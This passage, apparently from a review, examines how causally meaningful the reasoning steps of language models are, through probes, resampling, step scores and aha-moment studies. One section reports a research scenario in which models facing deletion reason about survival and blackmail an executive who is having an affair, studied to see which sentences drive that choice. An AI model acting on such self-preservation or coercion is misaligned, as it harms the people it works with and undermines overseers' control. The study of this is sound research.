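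The paraphrase test is good evidence that these features respond to a passage's wording. But the test is very strict, because a feature that is right most of the time can still fail if a determined search finds a few exceptions. Deciding which features passed also relied partly on Gemini, so the results depend partly on what Gemini classifies as reasoning.

### Do the probe's controls answer the objection?

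Jeong and colleagues' results are compatible with these failures, partly because the two studies tested different things. Ma and colleagues examined single features that distinguish reasoning from web text. Jeong and colleagues used the whole hidden state to distinguish eight types of step within reasoning. A probe could easily read a signal spread over many features even if every single feature failed its test. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave this possibility open, and their mathematical argument gives some reason to think a sparse autoencoder would tend to miss such a signal.

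The controls answer the simplest version of the objection, that the probe depends on a few cue words. The probe still worked on spans that contained another operation's vocabulary, and identical words separated by operation in the middle layers. The router study found something similar when it ignored the first words of each segment.

The four controls for wording don't rule out a stronger version of the objection, that the probe responds to a combination of phrases, notation and context that usually accompanies an operation. None of them inserts an operation's typical words into other text or paraphrases a step while keeping the operation the same. The closest substitute is spans that happen to contain another operation's vocabulary, but those words may have little effect when the rest of the span is typical of its own label.

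One could test this directly by rewriting a deduction without "so" and "therefore" and checking whether the probe still identified it, then inserting those words into a span that only repeats given information. If the probe classified both spans correctly, the cue-word explanation would be much less plausible. The test would be practical because the probe already exists and a language model can write the paraphrases.

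### Writing a check and carrying one out

Even if controls ruled out wording as the explanation for a probe's success, the probe would not establish that the model performs the step its text describes. To write a sentence that reads as a check, a model has to represent that it is writing one, so that it can choose an opening such as "Let me verify", refer back to an earlier result and end with a verdict. A model writing a story in which an accountant re-adds a column of figures would need a similar representation, whether or not it added the figures itself.

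In the multiplication example from the first section, one model recalculates the product and the other copies it. A probe for checking could give both the same high score, and it would correctly identify the kind of sentence in each case. The masking test doesn't separate the two models either, because both need the preceding context to predict that a check comes next. Steering could make both write more checking sentences.

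How much a label shows about the model's computation depends on the operation it names. For some operations, writing the step is almost the same as performing it. A model that states the formula for the area of a circle has, for this purpose, recalled it, and a model that repeats the given numbers has extracted them. Written arithmetic is weaker evidence, because the model may have calculated the result, memorised it or worked backwards from an answer the user suggested. A mismatch is most possible with checking and backtracking, because these labels describe what the model does with an earlier result, and a model can write that it has confirmed a result without comparing it with anything.

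To support the process claim, researchers would need to find a hidden state that is present when the model carries out the operation and absent when it only writes similar words. For checking steps, they could apply a probe during the test from the first section, in which the model either corrects an altered result or copies it. If the probe gave the same scores in both cases before the text diverged, it would be detecting only the type of sentence.

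## Which labelled steps change the answer?

A probe can recognise checking sentences without showing whether they affect the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight types of sentence do. Calculations mattered most under one measure, while planning and expressions of doubt mattered most under another.

### Why two measures rank the types differently

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence as problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (which includes backtracking), result consolidation, self-checking or final answer. Active computation was the most common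 label, at 32.7% of sentences. Plan generation made up 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%.

The simpler measure is forced-answer importance. The researchers use forced answering 100 times just before a sentence and 100 times just after it. They compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

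Here p(a) is the share of answer a without the sentence, q(a) is its share with the sentence, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose that without the sentence, 40% of the answers are 19 and 60% are 20, and with it, 90% are 19 and 10% are 20. The divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The divergence would be 0 if the sentence made no difference to the shares.

Counterfactual importance uses the same formula but lets the model finish its reasoning:

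1. The researchers go back to the start of the sentence and let the model write the rest of the trace 100 times, including a new sentence in that position.
2. They keep only the continuations whose new sentence has a different meaning from the original. A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and their cosine similarity has to be below 0.8.
3. They compare the final answers of these continuations with those of 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

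Active computation had the highest forced-answer importance. Planning and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval.

One problem in the study, for example, asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and in later sentences it gets 419,430 and then 19. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled the trace, sentence 13 sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. Forced answering doesn't detect this effect, because at sentence 13 the model has only decided to convert the number and hasn't done it yet.

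The opposite happens with the calculations that follow. Each one adds a result the model can use if it has to answer immediately, so forced-answer importance is high. But resampling importance is low, because once the model has decided to convert the number, it will probably do the calculation even if its next sentence is different. Forced answering therefore measures what a sentence adds to the answer the model can give at that point, and resampling measures how much it redirects the rest of the trace.

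Bogdan and colleagues found a similar ranking in an 8-billion-parameter model, but they used the same ten problems. The model could easily get each of these problems right or wrong, and the choice of plan should matter most on such problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong enough model gets the right answer when resampled from any step. No step in such a trace would have counterfactual importance, even if the model used all of them. The estimates for computation are also less reliable, because resampling a calculation less often produces a sentence with a different meaning, which leaves few continuations to compare.

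### Checks based on attention

Bogdan and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer, concentrate on a few earlier sentences of the trace. These "receiver heads" attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to computation sentences. This partly agrees with the resampling results, although self-checking had fairly low counterfactual importance. Across individual sentences, the agreement was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between a sentence's attention score and its effect on later sentences under resampling.

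Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. These effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the effects found by resampling, rising to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. They consider the correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. But a rank correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. A sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention score, which could produce some of the agreement.

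Disabling 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy on 32 problems from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling 512 mostly different heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. The receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the experiment doesn't test whether the sentences they attend to matter.

### When the removed content comes back

If researchers remove a sentence from a trace, the model may write the same thing later, and the removal will seem to have no effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a version of resampling that accounts for this. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that it will be deleted that afternoon, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and labelled the sentences by type,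 such as self-preservation, leverage identification and plan generation.

They resample from a sentence and check whether a similar one appears in the new text. If it does, they resample from there, and repeat until no similar sentence appears. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate counterfactual importance using only continuations in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears.

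All types of sentence had about the same importance with the original measure, but planning sentences stood out with the new one. Self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003 with the new measure. They also disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences probably don't drive the blackmail, though they accept that a model could have a self-preservation goal even if writing it down has no effect.

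The planning result is less convincing than it looks because the new measure selects continuations by what the model writes later in them. If the removed sentence is a plan to threaten the executive, the measure keeps only the continuations in which the model never again writes anything like that plan. Few of those are likely to end in blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any influence. This selection affects self-preservation sentences less, because a model can easily write a threat without mentioning its survival.

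### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a score meant to separate steps that contribute to the answer from decorative ones. They alter a step by adding or subtracting up to 3 from the numbers in it, and they delete steps that contain no numbers. They then measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Let y be the answer the model gives after the full trace, s the step, C the steps before it, and s′ and C′ the altered versions. The score combines two differences:

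necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2.

P is the probability of y when the model is forced to answer right after the step. The necessity term shows whether the model needs the step when all the earlier steps are correct. The sufficiency term shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer when the numbers in the earlier steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues ignore the sign because a mistaken step that lowers the model's confidence is also influential.

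The sufficiency term handles repetition. In this invented example, a trace contains the calculation 1,410 + 282 = 1,692, followed by the sentence "So 47 × 36 is 1,692." The table shows the probability that the model answers 1,692 straight after the second sentence.

| | Second sentence says 1,692 | Second sentence altered to 1,694 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps correct | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 |

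The second sentence's necessity is only 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02, because the model can get 1,692 from the calculation without it. When the calculation is wrong, the second sentence raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.70, so its sufficiency is 0.60 and its full score is 0.31. If researchers altered each sentence separately in the finished trace, both might seem unimportant, even though altering them together would change the answer.

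A high sufficiency score shows that the model can use the second sentence when the calculation is wrong, but not that it used it in the original trace, where it could have copied the number from the calculation instead.

### Redundancy in real traces

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, reports a real case of this. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, then rewrote its traces in a standard form so that 256 traces differed only in their numbers. For 111 + 435, part of the trace reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed one or both copies of 511 and recorded how often the model's next result matched the change. For example, changing 511 to 611 should turn 541 into 641.

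| Number changed | Next result matches the change |
|---|---|
| First copy of 511 | 9.4% |
| Second copy of 511 | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100% |

When the two copies of the written sum agreed, the model followed them every time, even though the sum was wrong and the model could have worked out the right one from the question. A researcher who changed only one copy would wrongly conclude that the model mostly ignores the written sum. Similarly, in the last steps, changing only the final statement of the total never changed the answer, but changing the last two statements changed it in 99.2% of cases.

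Redundancy also affects longer traces. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from deleting single steps or replacing them with filler such as "Let me think...". It attributes these results to the model's ability to recover the answer from the remaining steps.

### How many steps are decorative?

Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, had a larger share than Nemotron3-Super-120B.

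Most scores are very low, and a few are very high. For a 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout a trace, with somewhat higher scores towards the end.

These shares probably overstate how much of a trace is useless, because the score relies on forced answering, which can't detect a step's influence through later steps. In the base-16 problem, the model might give 19 almost no probability if it had to answer right after sentence 13, with or without that sentence. The score would then be close to zero, even though resampling identifies the sentence as a turning point. This would also help explain why scores rise towards the end, where the model has more of the results it needs.

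The sufficiency term doesn't always remove the redundant information either. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than one hundred-billionth, whether or not the earlier steps are also altered. But the researchers alter only the numbers in the earlier steps, and those steps end with "cos x / sin x = cot x", which contains no numbers and so stays unchanged. The model can still get the answer from that line, so the example doesn't show what it would do if the check were its only source.

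Calculations made up most of the low-scoring steps, but they are also common, so this doesn't mean they are especially likely to be decorative. Zhao and colleagues' rules classify almost any step with digits or mathematical operators as a calculation unless it fits a more specific type, such as verification.

### Removing the low-scoring steps

Removing many steps at once tests redundancy better than altering them one at a time. If low-scoring steps seemed unimportant only because other low-scoring steps made them redundant, removing them together should lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from what was left. It kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first.

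The score therefore identifies many steps that the model doesn't need once the trace is written. But the model may have needed them to write the remaining steps. For example, a plan may have led the model to do a calculation, even if the model can then read the answer off the finished calculation without the plan.

Training a model on shortened traces comes closer to testing this, because the model then has to write the steps itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average trace fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third (they report it as 66%). On easier word problems, the traces became 20% shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So the model could learn to leave out much of the text, although training can also change how it solves the problems.

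### Making a model use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls whether a model uses a step. They subtracted the average hidden state of steps that scored zero from the average for steps that scored at least 0.9, and steered with the result in two tests:

- **Engagement.** The model answers correctly even though the researchers have altered the numbers in a step. They add the direction to the hidden states over that step. If the answer becomes wrong, they conclude that the model is now using the altered step.
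- **Disengagement.** An altered step makes the model answer wrongly. They subtract the direction over that step. If the answer becomes right, they conclude that the model is now ignoring it.

The table gives the range of results across three models and three collections of problems, using the most effective layer each time.

| Answers that changed | Chosen direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
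| Engagement | 14.0% to 59.5% | 1.5% to 21.5% |
| Disengagement | 35.3% to 91.2% | 20.6% to 76.5% |

The disengagement results are weak evidence for a special direction, because random vectors also restored many correct answers. The highest figure was 91.2%, against 76.5% for a random vector on the same problems. Disturbing an altered number in almost any way may be enough to stop the model from copying it.

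In the engagement test, the chosen direction did much better than random ones. It also increased the model's attention to the step by 193% on average. But the test counts any wrong answer as a success, even one unrelated to the altered number, so some of the effect may be disruption. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter rule in a task where the model must follow a chain of two to six facts. It counts a step as load-bearing only if the model gives the exact answer that the altered step implies, and counts other changed answers as disrupted. Applying that rule to the engagement test would show how often the model followed the altered step.

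### Edits that change how the model works

Kang and colleagues found evidence that a model treats an edited step differently from one it wrote. They recorded attention weights from unedited runs on 20 other additions and imposed them on runs in which they had changed the second copy of 511 or its equivalent. The model's next result matched the change in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% when the model computed its own weights. Imposing weights from other edited runs gave only 14.7%, so fixing the weights can't by itself explain the increase.

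Editing a number seems to make the model rely on it less. A low score in an editing experiment may therefore mean that the model detected a mistake in a step it normally relies on heavily. This applies directly to the True-Thinking Score, since a changed number often contradicts the numbers around it. However, imposing attention weights worked less well for the first addition in the trace, where it often led to numbers consistent with neither the original value nor the edited one.

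Kang and colleagues also found that steps in the same trace differed in how much the next result depended on them. Across the five steps they tested, the next result matched the change in 39.3% of cases on average. Often the model gave some probability to both the original result and the changed one, so the next result could depend partly on the step and partly on information the model could get elsewhere. They describe this as a mixture of real computation and post-hoc justification. But a model that finds two conflicting copies of a number and uses the question to work out which is right is correcting an error, and it need not have known the answer in advance. With other prompts, and in a model trained to imitate R1, the next result depended on most steps either almost entirely or hardly at all.

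One response to these problems is to define a step's importance by whether the computation behind it, rather than its text, mediates the model's answer, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) does. Another is to use only text that the model might have written. Macar and colleagues compared sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern from four sources: handwriting by researchers, another model, a different trace by the same model, and resampling the model at that point. In the blackmail scenario, sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, while resampled sentences sometimes prevented it completely.

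The resampled sentences fit their context better than the handwritten ones, but they may also be more informative. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is vague, whereas the resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to a specific idea in the previous sentence. In maths, the model did not react to resampled sentences more often than to handwritten ones. The table shows how often the model ignored an insertion or changed plan in the text just after it.

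| Source of the sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Changed plan, blackmail | Ignored, maths | Changed plan, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. The finding that edits understate a step's influence comes mainly from decisions such as whether to blackmail someone, so it may not hold as strongly for maths, which most studies that code reasoning traces use.

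### How long an altered step keeps its effect

An edit can also affect the hidden states for a while without affecting the answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li and colleagues tracked this with a method they call Concept Walk. They gave Qwen3-4B requests for playlists, some of them harmful, and found a safety direction by comparing the model's hidden states on safe and unsafe requests. For each step of a trace, they averaged the hidden states over the step's tokens and calculated the average's cosine similarity with the safety direction. They then inserted a flawed step halfway through the trace and let the model continue.

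Li and colleagues separated "hard" cases, in which the inserted step changed the model's decision, from "easy" ones, in which it didn't. The similarity to the safety direction shifted in both, but it stayed different for many steps in hard cases and soon returned to its earlier course in easy ones. They take this as a sign that the trace is part of the computation in hard cases and largely decorative in easy ones.

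The contrast is partly a result of the method, because they sorted the cases by whether the decision changed. If a model argues for a different decision, its later text will differ, and so will the hidden states over that text. The brief shift in easy cases is more informative, because it suggests that the model processed the inserted step and then moved away from it. An experiment that measured only the final answer would record no effect in these cases.

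### Does a label predict a step's influence?

A label gives some indication of how that kind of step matters on average, but only for a particular measure. Planning sentences tend to redirect the rest of a maths trace, and calculations tend to change what the model can answer immediately. The label is a poor guide to how much a single step matters. The additions that Kang and colleagues studied had the same wording and function in every trace, yet the model followed a changed number in some traces and not in others.

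A step can also affect later steps more than it affects the answer. In one incorrect trace from *Thought Anchors*, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The calculation "187 − 98 = 89" made the model 24 percentage points more likely to write that this seemed "quite a large difference", and 17 points more likely to go through its steps again. The model still answered 89 instead of the correct 90. A measure based only on the answer would miss these effects.

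Influence can also be spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model longer and longer portions of each trace without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Scoring each sentence separately could therefore make all of them look unimportant.

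A sentence's apparent meaning can also be misleading about its effect on the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already made that answer nearly certain. They report that describing a candidate as overqualified generally counted against an interview. Yet for four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the five sentences that most increased the chance of a "yes", by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points.

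## Do backtracking and checking mark real changes of mind?

A sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" in a trace naturally reads as a change of mind. That reading combines three claims: that the model was uncertain, that its answer changed, and that the new answer was better. Studies of backtracking and checking often seem to contradict each other because they test different claims.

### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

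The best-known example comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and no worked examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces a response from partway through training, which includes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its approach.

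*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on these models, also reports a count of ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. R1-Zero's responses got longer over the same period, so the words may not have become more common per sentence.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Understanding Aha Moments*, that aha moments help models solve hard problems by changing the models' estimates of how hard the problems are. Their evidence comes from comparing small models trained to imitate R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The two groups differ in much more than whether they write "wait", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of aha moments.

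*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) casts doubt on whether reinforcement learning created this behaviour. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" when given 500 maths questions. R1-Zero reflected more often, but this reflection wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

### Does hesitation in the text signal uncertainty?

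In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared what models wrote with how confidently a probe predicted their final answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark "inflection points", meaning steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. They called a trace high-confidence if the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the trace. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces met this condition.

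| Inflection points per step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| R1, reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| R1, realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| R1, backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| R1, all types | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS, all types | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as common per step in traces without constant high confidence as in traces with it. This is good evidence that they tend to signal uncertainty, but the abstract makes the much stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that about 15% of its inflection points were in the high-confidence traces. The same calculation gives about 10% for GPT-OSS.

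The comparison also doesn't directly test for large shifts. A trace in which the probe's confidence stayed at 80% throughout would still count among the "other" traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points are genuine when they appear, but by their own standard, the ones in high-confidence traces are exceptions.

If these passages record a change of mind, they should occur near a change in the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the leading answer's probability shifted by at least 20% from one step to the next, and checked for inflection points within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without a shift, which suggests that the words follow the internal change. They did not find this pattern on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed to come before the shifts, although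 on MMLU they were also more common after them.

These patterns changed substantially when the researchers used other thresholds or window lengths, and they conclude there is no consistent order. Even a consistent order would be hard to interpret, because the attention probe reads the hidden states over all the text so far. If a model writes "Wait, in Python 3 this is an error", the probe's prediction may change because that information is now in the text.

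Yang and colleagues measured uncertainty differently, by averaging the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in each sentence. Sentences such as "Is that possible?" had lower averages than sentences that restated the problem. But this measures uncertainty about wording. A model can express a doubt in more ways than it can restate a given fact, so the averages would differ even if the model were sure of its answer.

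Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a quick guess when it reads the question and reflects more if its reasoning leads to a different answer. In one example, R1's guess for a simple problem was 2. It soon worked out the correct answer, 3, but kept going back over it.

To estimate the guess, they had the model answer 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions into two halves by how far these answers were from the one it gave after reasoning. In their main results, across three models and three collections of questions, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. The models took about as long to reach their first answer whatever the size of the gap, and the difference came mostly from what they wrote afterwards. This suggests that the longer traces weren't simply due to harder questions.

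In a further experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the input as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model had reached an answer. The text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy changed little. They take this as evidence that rereading the question revives the model's first guess. But a model also needs the question to check whether it has used the right numbers, so deleting it should shorten real checks too. Their other experiment, in which they trained the model to have particular first guesses, is more convincing. They found that wrong guesses led to more reflection and correct ones to less.

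Hesitation can therefore signal a real conflict even when the written answer is already right. It also carries some information about which steps are wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,260 traces into short steps and used language models to label each step and its links to earlier ones. In three reasoning models, another language model judged 78.1% of steps to be correct when the trace later commented on them positively, compared with 66.2% when it later expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it later commented negatively. The comments are therefore informative, but nearly half of the steps that the models criticised were judged correct.

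### Does the answer change?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether reflection changes models' answers. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five collections of maths problems. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the problem and the trace, with its lines numbered. It marks every line that gives a candidate answer, without judging whether the answer is right.
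2. The researchers treat everything up to the first candidate as forward reasoning. The text between one candidate and the next counts as a reflection.
3. A program checks whether each candidate is correct.
4. They classify each reflection by comparing the candidates before and after it. If both are correct, or both are the same wrong answer, the reflection is confirmatory. If the first is wrong and the second is right, it is corrective.

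People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94% of them. In R1's trace about the robe, described earlier, every candidate is 3 bolts, so all the reflections are confirmatory.

In the full set of traces, more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory and usually fewer than 2% were corrective. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

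The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is because it includes reflections on answers that were already correct. An early-stopping experiment gives a better idea of its value. Kang, Deng and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one.

| | Accuracy when stopped at the first candidate | Accuracy with the full trace | Share of errors removed by continuing |
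|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AIME 2025 (among the hardest) | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Average of all five collections | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

The last column follows from the other two. On MATH-500, for example, continuing reduced the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. Some of this gain may come from the detector mistakenly stopping traces before the model had proposed an answer. Still, when few answers are wrong, continuing can remove a good share of the errors even if it seldom changes an answer.

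Kang, Deng and colleagues also found that models reflected more on easier problems. On MATH-500, the models reached a first candidate answer early and then went over it repeatedly. On the competition problems in AIME, they used more of the trace to reach a first candidate answer and reflected less afterward. The researchers conclude that models don't match their reflection to the difficulty of the task.

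That conclusion depends on what counts as reflection. If a model makes an error in the third line of a long solution and corrects it in the fourth, the method does not count the correction, because there is no candidate answer yet. A hard problem offers many opportunities for such corrections. Lee and colleagues found an average of 19.1 checks on individual steps per trace, compared with 6.1 checks on a finished answer, so a study that starts counting at the first candidate answer probably misses most of the checking.

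Checks on individual steps also have more effect. When a trace explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original was already right 64% of the time, and the replacement was right 84% of the time. Replacements were used in reaching a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. Language models found the corrections and judged the steps, and the figures cover only steps that were corrected.

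But a trace can also identify a problem without resolving it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words. It tracked the candidate answers in each trace, the evidence for them, and whether the two fitted together. Depending on the model, no effective revision followed in 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces that mentioned a conflict. Models also dropped between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better interpretations they found. A coder would be right to label these passages as reconsideration, even though the passages often didn't help the model.

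Conversely, a model can change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in hidden states instead of text. It counted a change of mind when one answer led for at least three steps in a row, and then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases for one type of model, and counting words such as "wait" would have missed all of them.

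### Does the answer improve?

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set a higher standard for an aha moment. They trained models with reinforcement learning and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. At each checkpoint, the models answered the same questions many times. A question q has an aha moment at checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

1. Pᵢ(correct | q) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i, so the model had consistently failed on the question.
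2. Pᵢ(shift | q) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i, so it had rarely changed strategy partway through a trace.
3. Pₖ(correct | q, shift) − Pₖ(correct | q) > δ₃, so at checkpoint k, traces with a change of strategy are correct more often than traces overall.

The researchers choose the three δ thresholds. The definition applies to a question at a stage of training, so it can't identify an aha moment in a single trace. It also excludes ordinary corrections on any question the model could already sometimes answer. Aha moments under this definition are therefore bound to be rare, and the formal test picked out only 1.79% of samples.

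The results for the looser category of shifts are more informative. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro collected over a million traces on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They counted a trace as having a shift if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that it changed strategy. About 6.31% of traces had a shift. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

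That comparison is misleading because it combines the three tasks. The table shows them separately for the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| | Crosswords | Maths | Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 83,200 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Traces with a shift | 1.2% | 2.6% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy with a shift | 20.1% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy without a shift | 9.6% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Estimated effect on the same problem (percentage points) | +3.3 | −8.3 | 0.0 |

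More than 80% of the traces with a shift come from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solves with or without one. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, though the difference on the same problem could be due to chance. The main evidence against the usefulness of shifts comes from maths, where traces with a shift scored 18.4 points lower. Comparing traces on the same problem reduces that gap to 8.3 points, so more than half of it arises because shifts are more common on problems the model tends to get wrong.

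This fits the evidence from *Reasoning Theater*. If models shift direction when uncertain, shifts will be more common in traces that are already going badly, and those traces will be less accurate even if shifting helps. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but some attempts still go wrong before the shift. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call shifts symptoms of unstable inference, and their data support that description better than the claim that shifts are harmful.

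The scale of the models also limits the result. The main experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and at most 1,000 training steps, which raised the smallest model's maths accuracy only from 31% to 35%. The researchers also tested the much larger R1, but the share of its maths traces with shifts was 4.96% under one count and at most 0.25% under another.

Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-4B, a small model with full training in reasoning. They generated eight traces for each of 250 maths problems and compared traces on the same problem. Accuracy was 26.7 percentage points higher in traces with self-correction, but only 7.8 points higher in a version of the model without reasoning training. Across all their language models, traces that contained some failure, such as a logical error, were 39 points more likely to end in a correct answer if they also contained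 self-correction.

Nyandwi and colleagues count only revisions of an earlier step as self-correction, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also count a switch from a failing strategy to another one. Nyandwi and colleagues' judge also had access to the correct answers, which may have inflated the benefit of self-correction. The benefit was smaller in larger models. In one family of models that answer questions about images, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 points at 32 billion.

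Expressions of doubt are different from corrections. Traces in which a language model expressed uncertainty were 13.9 points less accurate overall, but the difference was close to zero (+0.6) when Nyandwi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's traces on the same problem. Models therefore seem to say "I'm not sure" because the question is hard, and saying it doesn't seem to make the answer better or worse.

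### When the prompt to reconsider comes from outside

Telling a model to reconsider can separate the effect of reconsidering from the circumstances in which the model does so on its own. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro let a model answer once, then ran it again with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, accuracy rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

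The 8.41-point gain is the average for all the maths samples, although the abstract links it to high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. The gain was larger among the most uncertain fifth of samples, where shifts that the model made by itself did not reliably help. The main comparison doesn't include a second attempt with a neutral sentence in place of the instruction to reconsider, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from that instruction.

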